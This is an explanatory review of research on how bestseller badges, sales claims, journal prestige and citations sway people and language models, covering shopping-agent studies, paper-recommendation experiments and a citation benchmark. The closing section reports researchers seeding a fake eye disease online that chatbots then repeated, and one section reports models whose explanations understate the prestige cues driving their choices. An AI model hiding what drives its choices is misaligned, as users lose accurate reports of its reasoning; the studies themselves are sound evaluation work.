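Shops decide which products get a badge. Bansal, Banerjee and Chakraborty (2022), in *These Deals Won't Last!*, recorded the badges on 12 shopping sites in India twice a day for 45 days. Of 62,889 products, 43% had a badge at some point, with labels such as "Best Seller", "Amazon's Choice" or "Only 5 Left in Stock". Some warnings of scarcity or urgency never went away, and products without badges seemed to have higher customer ratings than those with them. It is therefore risky to assume that a shop gives badges to the products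 its customers like best, though the comparison covers badges of every kind and doesn't show that bestsellers in particular were rated lower.

### Bestsellers that contradict one another

Nutrition is a good subject for testing whether popular books are accurate, because nutrition books make definite claims about the body and sell in large numbers. In their 2020 paper *Science, advocacy, and quackery in nutritional books*, Rebecca Marton, Xindi Wang, Albert-László Barabási and John Ioannidis examined the claims in bestselling nutrition books and found that the books gave conflicting advice.

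Conflict of this kind limits how accurate the books can be, whatever the science shows. If ten bestsellers tell every reader to eat more of a certain food and ten tell every reader to avoid it, at least ten of the twenty must be wrong on that point. The label "bestseller" can't help a reader choose between them, since all twenty have it.

The paper cannot supply a likelihood ratio for the bestseller label, because that would require a second group of nutrition books that sold poorly and a way of deciding which claims in both groups were correct. Obscure diet books may contradict one another just as often, in which case the label would be no evidence either way about a book's accuracy. Some of the disagreement may also come from authors writing for different readers, such as athletes and people with diabetes. Nutrition bestsellers may be unusually unreliable, because a book that promises a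 cure is easier to sell than one that recommends moderation. Bestsellers on other subjects, such as the history of the Second World War, might be much more reliable.

### Sales badges in simulated shops

Most of the evidence on how models respond to sales claims comes from shopping agents, models that compare products and choose one for a user. Cherep, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework for Studying AI Agent Behavior*, tested 17 models in more than 80,000 trials. In each trial, the model had two product pages open in separate tabs and had to add the better product to its cart. The researchers' software, ABxLab, altered the pages before the model saw them, for instance by adding a sentence under one product's title or changing a price.

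"This product is a best seller!" had the third-largest average effect of the ten sentences the researchers tested. Only a "buy one, get one free" offer and a claim that the product was the top pick of Wirecutter, a well-known review site, had larger effects. The table gives each sentence's average effect on four of the models, in percentage points. The researchers reversed the sign for the two negative sentences, one of which warned that the buyer could not return the product.

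| Who chose | Ratings and prices may differ | Same rating | Same rating and price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 37.2 | 43.8 | 55.9 |
| GPT-5 | 13.4 | 21.7 | 53.3 |
| o3 | 7.7 | 18.7 | 48.4 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 1.4 | 2.4 | 9.7 |
| People | 9.9 | Not tested | Not tested |

The last column doesn't prove Cherep and colleagues' conclusion that agents are strongly biased choosers. If two products have the same price and rating, even slight evidence that one is better is a good reason to choose it every time, so a perfectly rational shopper might show an effect of nearly 100 points. The added sentence affected GPT-5's choices about four times as much when ratings and prices could not help it choose as when they could. That difference is at least in the right direction, because a weak signal should matter less when better evidence is available.

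The first column is more worrying, especially for Claude Sonnet 4. The sentences moved its choices by 37 points even when the products could differ in rating and price. They moved 30 people given the same choices by only 10 points, perhaps because people recognised them as sales talk. But the differences between products were often small, with ratings at most ten points apart on a 100-point scale, so there was not always strong evidence for choosing the other product.

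A model can show a small effect for reasons other than good judgment. The sentences hardly changed GPT-4.1 Nano's choices, but only because it nearly always chose the product it had viewed first. In the two tests with matched ratings, most of the other models also favoured a product for its position, more often the one viewed second.

The researchers also gave six of the models a description of the user. When they said the user did not trust expert recommendations, the effect of the added sentences nearly disappeared. When they said the user valued such recommendations highly, the models followed the sentences almost every time and largely ignored price and rating. Khan and colleagues had much less success when they asked models to disregard the reputations of news outlets, which the models had learned in training rather than from the page.

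A badge from the shop deserves more trust than a sentence from the seller, since the seller can't simply type it. In *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*, Allouah, Besbes and colleagues (2025) tested such a badge in a mock shop that displayed eight products at a time. They used eight types of product, from toothpaste to washing machines, and created 500 random arrangements for each. Each time, they shuffled the products' positions, changed their prices and ratings slightly, and assigned the labels "Overall Pick", "Sponsored" and "Only X Remaining" at random, so a product's quality could not explain the effect of its label.

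In the October 2025 version of the paper, the "Overall Pick" badge raised the chance of being chosen from a baseline of 10% to 24.3% with Claude Sonnet 4, 19.9% with GPT-4.1 and 42.6% with Gemini 2.5 Flash. These figures come from a statistical model of the choices in which a badge multiplies the odds, by 2.9 for Claude Sonnet 4. That turns odds of 1 to 9 into 2.9 to 9, or a 24% chance. The "Sponsored" label lowered the same 10% baseline to between 7.9% and 8.9%, so the models responded differently to an endorsement and an advertisement.

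By the same estimates, the badge had about the same effect as an extra 0.22 stars in customer rating for Claude Sonnet 4, 0.10 for GPT-4.1 and 0.35 for Gemini 2.5 Flash. Giving the badge this weight may be reasonable if the shop bases it on information that customers can't see, such as return rates. If the badge only reflects the ratings and prices already on the page, the models are counting the same evidence twice. "Overall Pick" is the shop's recommendation, not a statement about sales, so these results are only a rough guide to how the models would treat a bestseller badge.

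### Putting a price on a sales claim

How often a model chooses the labelled product is a poor measure of a strong claim, because two claims of very different strength can both make the model choose it every time. In *A Cue's Hidden Price* (October 2026), Buecheler, Berbeglia and Guo solved this problem by raising the labelled product's price until the model chose it only half the time. They call the extra cost at that point the claim's price-equivalent.

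In one comparison, the researchers used two pairs of over-ear headphones with the same price ($129.99), specifications, average rating (4.4 stars) and number of ratings. They added a sentence to one description: "Our best-selling model, chosen by over 10,000 customers." They then asked the model which pair it would recommend and told it to reply only "Left" or "Right".

They repeated the question 24 times at each of eight prices, from no increase to 26% extra. The bestseller was on the left in half of these trials, and each of the two products had the sentence in half, so neither position nor a preference for one description could produce the result. Suppose the model still chose the bestseller in 18 of the 24 trials at 8% extra ($140.39) but in only 6 at 12% extra ($145.59). These counts are illustrative. The halfway point then comes from a straight line between the two prices:

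price-equivalent = lower premium + (share at lower premium − 50%) / (share at lower premium − share at higher premium) × gap between premiums

This gives 8% + (25 / 50) × 4%, or 10%, which is the actual result for these headphones with GPT-4o. The sentence therefore offset about $13 of extra cost. For an overall figure, the researchers averaged the choices for six pairs of headphones and earbuds, then found the halfway point. For GPT-4o it was 12.9%, or about $17 on a $130 product. Testing one sentence on one model this way took 1,152 trials, and the main study had 113,472.

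The overall figures for GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.6 were as follows:

| Sentence added to one product | GPT-4o | Claude Sonnet 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| "A popular choice." | 0.7% | 0.2% |
| "Chosen by over 1,000 customers." | 1.3% | 0.4% |
| "Our best-selling model, chosen by over 10,000 customers." | 12.9% | 1.8% |
| "The #1 best-selling model, chosen by over 100,000 customers." | 21.4% | 8.0% |
| "Recommended by audio experts." | 19.8% | 1.6% |
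| "Each unit has a printed serial number on the housing." | 2.0% | 0 or less |

The sentence about the serial number is a control, because it gives no reason to prefer the product. GPT-4o still chose that product 99% of the time when the prices were equal, almost as often as it chose the bestseller. A study that compared choices only at equal prices would have found hardly any difference between the two. GPT-4o stopped choosing the product with the serial number when it cost 2% more, but kept choosing the bestseller until it cost about 13% more.

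When the rival product had a neutral sentence of similar length, the bestseller claim still had a 10.6% effect on GPT-4o. Most of the effect therefore came from the claim's content. The stronger sentences changed both the wording and the number of customers, so the jump from 1.3% to 12.9% could be due to the word "best-selling", the increase from 1,000 customers to 10,000, or both.

### Which claims the models discounted

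The effect of a recommendation on GPT-4o depended on who made it. In a second set of tests with coffee machines, "Recommended by coffee experts" was worth 21.6%, but "Recommended by audio experts" was worth only 1.9%. Jev, a TypeSafe AI model that returns a choice with a probability instead of writing text, reacted more strongly. In 144 trials at equal prices, it never chose the coffee machine recommended by audio experts. Similarly, models favoured a medical journal for health papers but not for computer vision papers.

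The models differed a good deal in how they responded to sales claims. Jev's price-equivalent was 2.0% for the plain bestseller claim and 15.4% for the "#1" version. The small model Nova Micro kept choosing the bestseller even at more than double the price, but it largely ignored price. When two identical products differed only in price, it chose the one that cost 10% more in 44% of trials. A price-equivalent depends on both how strongly a claim affects the model's choices and how sensitive the model is to price, so price-equivalents are hard to compare across models without a test like this.

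GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.6 are easier to compare because both almost never chose the more expensive of two identical products when it cost 10% more. When prices were equal, GPT-4o chose the product with the ordinary bestseller claim every time, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 chose it 71% of the time. This suggests that the claim influenced Claude less, although a model's response to price can change when the page includes a claim.

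The 1.8% for Claude depends heavily on how it is calculated, though, and is a poor guide to how Claude would treat a particular pair of headphones. Measured separately for each of the six pairs, its price-equivalents for the same sentence ranged from zero to over 26%, with a median of 10%. The overall figure is lower because Claude quickly abandoned the bestseller in some pairs, which pulled the average share below half while it still favoured the bestseller in others. For the "#1" claim, the median was 19% and the overall figure was 8.0%.

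The results also depended on other design choices. GPT-4o's price-equivalent for the ordinary bestseller claim ranged from 10.2% to 17.7% across four phrasings of the question. Jev's rose from 2.0% to 10.8% when it received the same information in a structured format. Buecheler and colleagues recommend trusting the order of the claims and the rough size of their effects more than the exact percentages.

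The researchers also tested whether the effects of several claims about one product add together. They showed GPT-4o headphones with every combination of a sales claim, a store associate's recommendation and a notice that only five were left. The effects were consistent with simple addition, though six pairs of products were too few to rule out moderate departures from it. Adding the effects is reasonable if each claim provides separate information, but not if the same marketing department wrote all the claims.

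Most of the models are old. The researchers ran the main tests in July 2026, more than two years after GPT-4o came out. GPT-4o mini, Nova Micro and the two Llama models also date from 2024, and Claude Haiku 4.5 from 2025. Claude Sonnet 4.6, from early 2026, was the newest apart from Jev, and Android Developers' *Changelog* (2026) lists its successor, Claude Sonnet 5, under 8 July. The models in the two earlier shopping studies date from 2024 and 2025. Newer models may be more or less sceptical of sales claims, and the gap between GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.6 is a poor basis for predicting which, because different companies built them.

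### Satisfied customers and correct facts

A shopper has fairly good reason to take sales into account. Headphone buyers find out within days whether their headphones are comfortable and how they sound. Disappointed buyers can return them, write a bad review or warn their friends, which reduces later sales. Suppose 30% of the headphones that would satisfy most buyers reach 10,000 sales, compared with 10% of the others. A claim of 10,000 sales would then have a likelihood ratio of 3 and would raise an even chance of satisfaction to 75%.

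A bestseller claim adds less information when the page already shows customer ratings. In the headphone test, both products had 4.4 stars from 4,400 people, and the model could already infer from those ratings much of what it could have learned from 10,000 purchases. A premium of $17 therefore looks high, but it is hard to call it a mistake, because the headphones were invented and nobody knows which a customer would have preferred. Buecheler and colleagues don't call it one, and say that a price-equivalent includes any real information in the claim. Satisfaction is also not the same as quality. Cherep and colleagues cite research which found that customers' ratings often match objective measures of a product poorly.

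Books get the same sort of feedback about whether people enjoy them. A dull thriller will disappoint its first readers, and they will tell others. But if a popular history gives the wrong year for a hospital's opening, almost none of its buyers will notice, and those who do are unlikely to ask for their money back. Such errors hardly affect sales, so strong sales are practically no evidence that a book is free of them.

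The likelihood ratio could differ from 1 for several reasons. A book with a million readers is more likely to have one who knows the right year and writes to the publisher, who can correct the next printing. Large publishers may also sell more books and employ better editors. But a surprising claim is often easier to sell than a careful one, and some claims are surprising because they are false. Which effect is larger probably depends on the subject.

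How much weight a bestseller label should have therefore depends on the user's question. The label is nearly the whole answer to "Which diet book is everyone reading?", somewhat useful for "Which diet book would my sister enjoy?", and almost useless for "Does this diet lower blood pressure?" All three shopping studies asked models something like the second question. Buecheler and colleagues' method also relies on price as a common scale, which has no obvious equivalent when a model has to decide which of two dates is correct.

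It is uncertain whether models make this distinction. GPT-4o gave no extra weight to audio experts on coffee machines, which suggests that a model can recognise when a credential is irrelevant. But the models that Schuster and colleagues tested favoured the more popular newspapers and accounts even on dates of birth. A model might discount an expert in the wrong field and still give weight to a bestseller on any subject. An experiment could test this by attaching the headphone sentences to two books that disagree about a date.

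## Publisher, journal and author prestige

A bestseller label shows that people bought a book, while a respected publisher's name suggests that somebody competent read it before publication. A scientific journal's name suggests this even more strongly. How much either name should raise a reader's confidence depends on what the editors and reviewers check.

### What book publishers check

An imprint is a brand within a publishing company, with its own editors and reputation. The editors choose manuscripts partly for quality and partly for likely sales, and help authors improve them. A copy-editor corrects the language and may query a doubtful date, and a lawyer usually reads any book that risks a libel suit. But few publishers of general non-fiction pay anyone to verify a book's claims. Their contracts typically make the author responsible for accuracy, so an author who wants a fact-checker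 often has to hire one.

Published books can contain serious errors. In 2019 Naomi Wolf published *Outrages*, a book about the treatment of gay men in Victorian Britain. During a radio interview, the broadcaster Matthew Sweet told her she had misread the phrase "death recorded" in old court records. She thought it meant a man had been executed, but it meant the judge had spared him. Her American publisher cancelled its edition.

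University presses are usually stricter than general imprints, because they send manuscripts to outside scholars before accepting them. A general imprint publishes a much wider range of books, and a model that trusted its name would have to trust them all. In an essay for *Publishers Weekly*, Sean Manning, the publisher of Simon & Schuster's flagship imprint, described some of its old titles, including the civil rights history *Parting the Waters* and a 1975 guide to improving one's sex life with spells and potions.

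### Praise from other authors

Many covers also carry blurbs, short endorsements from other writers. Publishers usually ask authors early on whom they know and expect them to find their own endorsers, according to The Bookseller's *To blurb or not to blurb* (2025). This puts newcomers with few contacts at a disadvantage, and friends who praise each other's books are sometimes accused of nepotism.

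In the same essay, *Why Simon & Schuster's Flagship Imprint Won't Require Blurbs Anymore*, Manning announced that from 2025 his authors would no longer have to obtain blurbs. The imprint had never had a formal rule, but it had expected authors, agents and editors to do everything they could to get them. Manning complained that this trade in favours "often rewards connections over talent". The change applies only to the flagship imprint, which still prints endorsements that writers offer freely, and two of its most anticipated novels of 2025 had three blurbs each.

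Manning points out that *Catch-22*, *Psycho* and *All the President's Men* had no blurbs on their first printings. These examples show that a book can succeed without blurbs, but he picked them from the imprint's successes, so they can't tell us whether blurbs help the average book.

Blurbs are also weak evidence of accuracy because readers never see the refusals. A cover with three blurbs looks the same whether the author asked three writers or twenty. The endorsers may be judging the prose, or returning a favour. The new policy may make the imprint's blurbs a little more informative, since fewer of them should be favours, but readers can't tell which ones are.

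### Do prestigious journals publish more reliable work?

Scientific journals check claims more directly. An editor sends each promising manuscript to a few specialists, who judge whether the methods support the conclusions and can ask for more experiments. These reviewers rarely repeat the work or examine the raw data, so they are more likely to notice a weak design than an invented measurement.

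The most prestigious journals accept fewer than 10% of submissions, but Brembs (2018), in *Prestigious Science Journals Struggle to Reach Even Average Reliability*, reviewed research from several fields and found little sign that they select for reliability. If they did, their names would be good evidence that a finding is correct. Brembs ranked journals by impact factor, a measure based loosely on how often other papers cite their articles, because it closely matches the prestige that scientists attach to journals.

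Highly ranked journals tend to have more retractions, but Brembs gave this little weight. Journals retract only about 0.05% of papers, and a famous journal has more readers who might find an error. He looked instead for signs of careful work in the papers that were not retracted.

| What researchers measured | Result for higher-ranking journals |
|---|---|
| Quality of molecular structures | Below average in *Nature*, *Science*, *Cell* and two others |
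| Gene effects in 81 psychiatric studies | More exaggerated, with smaller samples |
| Ability to detect a real effect, in neuroscience and psychology | No difference in one study, worse in another |
| Random assignment in animal experiments | Reported less often |
| Errors in gene names and statistical results | More common |
| Standards of evidence in medicine | Better in two studies, no clear difference in two |
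| Duplicated images | Less common |
| Success when others repeated the experiments | No better than elsewhere |

Most of these are measures of method, not direct counts of false findings. Some of the differences may also have causes other than poor quality. Highly ranked journals, for example, may have more errors in gene names because they publish longer lists of genes. Brembs's most cautious conclusion, that a result's reliability does not depend on where it appeared, therefore seems safer than the suggestion that prestigious journals are worse. His own article contained a small mistake that survived review, originally giving the top journals' *rejection* rates as below 10%. He corrected this in a corrigendum.

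Later research on medical trials found a small advantage for highly ranked journals. Heidenreich, Eisemann and colleagues (2023), in *Study results from journals with a higher impact factor*, took 2,459 trial results from 446 meta-analyses, which combine the results of several trials into one pooled estimate. They treated the pooled estimate as the truth and calculated how far each trial was from it:

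relative deviation = trial's distance from the pooled estimate / average distance of the trials in that meta-analysis

If a trial puts the risk ratio for a treatment at 0.80 and the pooled estimate is 0.70, they are 0.13 apart on a logarithmic scale. If the average distance is 0.10, the trial's relative deviation is 1.3, or 1.3 times the average. Relative deviation fell by 0.026 for each unit of impact factor, adjusted for the general rise in impact factors over the years. An increase of five adjusted units, or about 20 points on the 2018 scale, would bring a typical trial about an eighth closer to the pooled estimate.

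Each trial also contributes to the pooled estimate, which could favour the large trials that famous journals publish. To reduce this bias, Heidenreich and colleagues excluded trials that made up half or more of a meta-analysis and adjusted for the weight of the remaining trials. They still call the impact factor a weak and impractical indicator because it explained only about 4% of the variation.

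A paper's citation count may not be much more informative than its journal's impact factor. *Citation counts and journal impact factors do not capture some indicators* examined both measures in the behavioural and brain sciences, partly with data from 190 replication attempts, 80 of them successful. As its title indicates, both measures missed some aspects of research quality.

A reader choosing between two peer-reviewed papers should therefore give the journals' ranks very little weight, perhaps slightly more for medical trials. These studies compared journals with one another, not with unreviewed work, so they don't show that peer review is worthless.

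### Ten papers with altered prestige

Language models respond to a paper's prestige when they recommend reading. For *Authority Bias in Conversational Search Engines for Academic Paper Recommendation* (2026), Jinadu, Ghazvinian and colleagues wrote 250 research questions on 25 computer science topics. For each question, they gave a model ten real papers and asked it to recommend one. They provided each paper's title, abstract, year, journal or conference, and citation count, as well as its authors' institutions and h-indices. An author with an h-index of 20 has written 20 papers that each have at least 20 citations.

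The researchers then changed the prestige details but left the titles and abstracts unchanged. In the swapped version, they exchanged the details of high- and low-standing papers. For example, a sentiment analysis paper from NAACL, a leading conference on language technology, had 767 citations and an author with an h-index of 167. They swapped its details with those of a paper from a little-known venue that had 60 citations and a top h-index of 7. In the boosted version, they gave a middling paper better details, such as 110 citations instead of 22 and an author with an h-index of 77 instead of 4.

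Eight models answered every question with the original, swapped and boosted details, under three different instructions. Of the 18,000 runs, 17,898 produced a usable answer. The ten papers stayed in the same order in all versions of a question, so their positions could not explain a change.

Swapping the details changed 39.2% of the recommendations, and boosting changed 21.7%. The last column shows how often each model picked a boosted paper compared with random choice, where 1 means equally often.

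| Model | Changed after swap | Changed after boost | Boosted papers picked, relative to chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 22.4% | 12.4% | 0.92 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 24.8% | 11.6% | 0.92 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 26.9% | 15.5% | 0.97 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 33.2% | 14.0% | 0.97 |
| DeepSeek-R1 8B | 41.9% | 35.4% | 1.14 |
| Mistral 7B | 49.7% | 22.0% | 1.01 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 51.6% | 28.8% | 1.43 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 63.2% | 35.2% | 1.10 |

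The rates also varied by topic. After a swap, they ranged from 15.7% for attention mechanisms to 57.8% for text summarisation. One possible reason is that some questions had an obvious best answer among the ten papers and others had several good ones.

To find out which details mattered most, Jinadu and colleagues ran a pilot in which all ten entries had the same title and abstract. They used the results to build an authority score, with each detail scaled from 0 to 1 within its topic:

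authority score = 0.353 × venue + 0.292 × median h-index + 0.187 × highest h-index + 0.137 × citations + 0.031 × institution

The conference or journal had the largest weight and the institution had almost none. These weights are only relative, and all five details together predicted the models' choices poorly. The pilot used three small models, Gemma 2, Llama 3.1 and Mistral, so it can't show whether GPT-5.4 or Claude Sonnet 4.6 also gives the most weight to the conference or journal.

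### How much of the change was due to prestige

Jinadu and colleagues attribute every changed recommendation to the prestige details, since nothing else in the prompt changed. But chatbots normally choose their words partly at random, and the researchers ran each prompt only once, so they did not measure how often a model would change its answer to an identical prompt.

This could make a large difference, because a model that picks one paper 80% of the time and another 20% will give different answers in 32% of pairs of identical runs (0.8 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.8). The researchers' method of extracting answers may have added more noise. Their software took the first number from 1 to 10 in a response as the recommendation, but DeepSeek-R1 writes out its reasoning first, so it may mention other papers before the one it chooses.

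The boosted results include the same random changes plus any effect of the boost, so they give a rough upper limit on the noise. Randomness should account for no more than about 21.7 of the 39.2 points, which leaves at least 17.5 for the swap. By the same calculation, the swap changed at least 10% of GPT-5.4's recommendations and 28% of Llama 3.1's.

Prestige also appears to have influenced which papers the models recommended. Top-tier papers made up 30% of the candidates. They made up 52.1% of the recommendations when shown with their own details, but only 32.5% after the swap. The share of low-tier papers rose from 11.8% to 20.2%. Random changes would have left these shares about the same.

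It is less clear how strongly prestige attracts a model. Only 40.9% of the recommendations that changed after a swap moved to a paper with a higher authority score, so the 39.2% doesn't measure how often models abandoned a paper for a more prestigious one. The low share doesn't show that prestige put the models off, because more than half of the original picks were already top-tier papers, which left little room to move up.

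After a boost, 68.2% of the changes went to a higher-scoring paper, which fits the study's argument better. But the models picked boosted papers only 1.06 times as often as they would have by chance (27.1% versus 25.6%). GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 picked them less often than chance.

Random choice is a poor baseline here, though, because middling papers made up 30% of the candidates but only 20.8% of the original recommendations. The boost raised their share to 22.8%. GPT-5.4 and Claude may therefore have picked the boosted papers more often than before, but still less often than chance. The study is also inconsistent about how many papers it boosted. It describes boosting one in each set of ten, but a random pick would then choose the boosted paper 10% of the time, not 25.6%.

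Because the titles and abstracts were real, some of the papers may also have been in the models' training data. A model trained on a famous paper could keep recommending it even when it was attributed to a less prestigious venue. Schuster and colleagues avoided this problem by using invented people and places.

Jinadu and colleagues count any response to the details as bias, because the user asked for the paper that best addressed a question. A reader can usually tell from an abstract whether a paper addresses the question, but not often whether its experiments were sound. Giving the venue some weight would make sense if prestigious venues were more reliable, but Brembs's evidence gives little reason to think they are. Citation counts are harder to judge, because someone new to a subject may well want a widely read paper even if it is no more accurate than the others.

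### The say-do gap

The three instructions tested whether a model could ignore prestige when told to. The neutral one asked for the paper that best addressed the question. The mild one told the model not to consider fame, institutions, h-indices or citation counts. The strong one also ruled out journals and conferences, and told the model to judge only by the abstract.

| Instruction | Explanations that mentioned prestige | Recommendations changed by swap |
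|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 31.6% | 44.2% |
| Mild | 13.4% | 41.9% |
| Strong | 7.6% | 31.4% |

The strong instruction reduced mentions of prestige by 24.0 points but changed recommendations by only 12.9. Jinadu and colleagues call this 11.1-point difference the say-do gap. Someone who read only the explanations would have thought the instruction had nearly solved the problem.

The comparison isn't quite fair, because no instruction can remove random changes. The raw rate of changes fell by 12.9 points from 44.2%, or by less than a third. If 20 points of each rate were random, the strong instruction would have reduced the changes due to prestige from 24.2% to 11.4%, or by about half. Mentions fell by three-quarters, so there would still be a gap, but a smaller one than in the raw figures.

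Counting words in explanations is also a crude measure of what a model discloses. The researchers' software searched for words connected with authority, but 28% of the mentions it found were about "impact" and 14% were about how recent a paper was. The mild and strong instructions also told the models to explain their choice by its technical merit or research content, and a model could comply simply by leaving out words about authority.

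Even so, the basic warning seems sound, especially because models differed in how often their explanations mentioned prestige. The rate was 8.3% for GPT-5.4 and 17.5% for Claude Sonnet 4.6, although swaps changed similar shares of their recommendations.

The mild instruction may have worked badly because it never mentioned journals or conferences, which had the largest weight in the pilot, so a model could follow it and still choose a paper for its venue. With GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.6, changes after a swap rose by 2.4 to 4.8 points. Jinadu and colleagues call this a backfire, but the rise was statistically significant only when they combined the three models. The test would be worth repeating several times before anyone concludes that mild instructions make good models worse.

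With the strong instruction, the share of recommendations that changed after a boost fell only from 21.8% to 21.0%. Jinadu and colleagues conclude that instructions help against swapped prestige but not inflated prestige. Another explanation is that most of the changes after a boost were random, so an instruction could do little to reduce them.

### Citations attached to true and false claims

In *Authority, Truth, and Citation Bias*, Khurana, Ramana RN and Kumar (2026) tested how citations affect whether a model answering a factual question judges a claim to be true. Their benchmark, AuthorityBench, uses 110,282 true and false claims about general knowledge, science, law and medicine. They tested each claim with a real citation, with an invented one and with no citation. Both the real and invented citations gave an author, a venue and a year.

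A smaller model, Qwen3-8B, compared each answer with the correct one and labeled it a hallucination or not. Three of the seven models tested answered the whole set, and the other four answered a balanced sample of 15,000 prompts. The table shows the results when the researchers added an invented citation.

| Model | Hallucination rate for true claims | Change for true claims | Change for false claims |
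|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 43.8% | +22.3 points | Fell |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 37.3% | +19.6 points | Fell |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 47.1% | +15.0 points | Fell |
| Gemma 4 31B | 22.7% | +10.2 points | Rose |
| Phi-4 Mini | 40.6% | +3.8 points | Rose |
| Gemma 3 4B | 24.1% | +3.7 points | Rose |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 16.3% | +3.2 points | Almost none |

Khurana and colleagues conclude that citations pressure models to deny facts they would otherwise get right. This is an odd effect for authority to have, because a model that deferred to citations would accept more of the cited claims, both true and false. Llama 3.1, GPT-5.4 mini and Claude Haiku 4.5 instead rejected more of them, so they made more mistakes about true claims and fewer about false ones.

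Suspicion of the citations would have been appropriate, because they were invented. Suppose a prompt attributes the true claim that water boils at a lower temperature on a mountain to a paper that does not exist. A good answer would confirm the claim and add that the paper can't be found. Qwen3-8B could label that answer only yes or no, with no separate label for doubts about the citation.

An example with made-up numbers shows how much this could matter. A model wrongly denies 18 of 100 true claims when they have no citation. With invented citations, it wrongly denies 20 and does not confirm another 17 because the source seems doubtful. If the judge labels all 37 as hallucinations, the hallucination rate rises by 19 points, about as much as GPT-5.4 mini's did, although the model made only two more factual errors.

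Conversely, a model might confirm a true claim but repeat the invented citation as real, which a judge could reasonably call a hallucination too. The published rates do not separate these cases from denials of the claim, so it is unclear how much the scoring penalized justified doubt. Two researchers also labeled 1,500 answers by hand and agreed 90.7% of the time. This is good evidence that people can apply the label consistently, but not that a yes-or-no label was the right choice.

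Real citations raised the rate for true claims in six of the seven models, by up to 15.6 points. This may not count against the suspicion explanation, because half of the citations came from a different field than the claim, and a model might sensibly doubt a claim about a film that cites a medical journal. The general knowledge claims had the highest rates with invented citations, at about 77% for both Llama 3.1 and Claude Haiku 4.5. These claims came from a dataset based on Wikipedia and had no academic citations, so the researchers took the details of their "real" citations from the other three fields.

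The wording of the citation made some difference. Citations that began with "According to" and the source tended to produce the highest rates, and those that gave only the author's name and the year produced the lowest rates in six of the seven models.

The prestige of an invented article's supposed venue had little effect on how often the models hallucinated. The researchers divided 480 journals and other venues into four tiers of prestige, and each model's hallucination rate varied by only 0.5 to 3.7 points between tiers. No model's rate rose or fell steadily with prestige.

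### Why choosing and judging can differ

Venue had the largest weight in Jinadu and colleagues' pilot and almost no effect in AuthorityBench. These results are compatible because a slight preference can determine the choice among ten papers that all seem relevant, as it did between equally priced products in the shopping tests.

A model's choice between sources can depend heavily on a prestige signal that has little effect on its estimate of whether a claim is true. Suppose a model rates two papers 7.0 and 7.1 for relevance and adds 0.2 for a famous conference. If only the lower-rated paper appeared there, the bonus reverses the model's choice. But if the same model already gives a claim a 95% probability of being true and a famous journal raises this to 96%, its verdict stays the same.

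The tests also presented venues differently. The recommendation test showed famous and obscure conferences side by side, along with the authors' h-indices. Khan and colleagues also had models choose between two names, and the models favoured a famous medical journal for papers on health. AuthorityBench, by contrast, gave a model one venue in one sentence, with nothing to compare it with.

AuthorityBench could also have missed an effect of prestige. If a famous journal made a model more willing to accept any claim, the model would make fewer errors on true claims and more on false ones. These changes could cancel out in a combined error rate, which the published comparison of tiers appears to use. A better test would report acceptance rates for true and false claims separately in each tier.

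A search assistant chooses sources and then judges their claims, and neither experiment covers both steps. An assistant that chooses only papers from famous conferences may give a one-sided answer even if it ignores prestige when judging their claims, because it never read the other papers.

### References and reviews

Models also favour well-known papers when they have no list to choose from. In *LLMs sharpen the Matthew effect in citations* (2026), Andres Algaba and colleagues gave GPT-4, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 text from 166 machine learning papers and asked them to suggest references. The suggestions had much higher median citation counts than the papers' own references, even after the researchers controlled for publication year, venue, title length and number of authors. A follow-up with 10,000 papers and about 275,000 suggested references found the same preference in other fields.

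The preference for highly cited papers may have more to do with memory than with judgment. A paper with thousands of citations appears thousands of times in the text that models learn from, so a model can recall it more easily than a paper with ten. The papers that models suggested often suited the subject, so the preference is hard for a user to notice.

The sociologist Robert Merton used the term "Matthew effect", after a verse in the Gospel of Matthew, for the tendency of famous scientists to get more credit for the same work. Language models could strengthen this effect. If researchers accept models' citation suggestions, the most cited papers will gain more citations, and later models will learn from text that mentions those papers even more often. Citation counts would then become a worse guide to what scientists find useful, much as download counts became a worse guide to which songs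 listeners liked. It is not yet known whether this has affected anyone's career.

An author's institution seems to matter more in peer review than it did in the recommendation test. In *Prestige over Merit* (2025), Anthony Howell and colleagues tested language models as reviewers and found that authors' affiliations influenced the models' assessments. Andrew Tomkins and colleagues found a similar bias in human reviewers in a 2017 experiment that compared reviewers who could see authors' names with those who could not.

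Jinadu and colleagues found that the institution had almost no weight, and they say this contradicts the assumption that institutional prestige drives models' bias. Their task is too different from manuscript review to support that. Their models were given the venue, the citation count and the authors' h-indices, which probably made the institution redundant. A new manuscript has no venue or citations yet, so the institution may be the only sign of prestige a reviewer has. Removing it is easy, and the reviewer loses little if the whole paper is there to read.

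### A disease from a fake preprint

In early 2024 Almira Osmanovic Thunström, a medical researcher at the University of Gothenburg, and her team invented an eye condition called bixonimania to see whether chatbots would repeat it. Its supposed causes included blue light from screens. According to Smithsonian magazine's *Scientists Invented a Disease to Test Whether A.I. Knew It Was Fake*, the team described the condition in two blog posts and two preprints, which are papers posted online before peer review.

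Anyone who read the preprints would have seen that they were jokes. The lead author's name translates as "lying loser", the funders included the Galactic Triad, and at least one preprint contained a statement that the entire paper was made up. Yet by April 2024, answers from Microsoft's Copilot were describing bixonimania as "an intriguing and relatively rare condition", and answers from Google's Gemini were attributing it to too much blue light.

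Osmanovic Thunström had given the authors a fake university because she expected models to rank universities highly as sources. In an interview for Scientific American's *This researcher made up a disease to test AI. It failed miserably*, she said she had not expected preprints to influence the models so much, since anything can end up on a preprint server. But blog posts had also spread the disease's name, starting more than a month before the first preprint. Nobody can tell how much the academic format added without a version of the hoax that used only blogs. The chatbots also had little else to find online, as with the hot-dog championship.

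The chatbot's answers depended on how users asked. When Osmanovic Thunström described only the symptoms, it began with ordinary explanations such as conjunctivitis and allergies. It suggested bixonimania after she ruled those out and mentioned long hours in front of a screen. A question that used the name was riskier because it implied that the condition existed.

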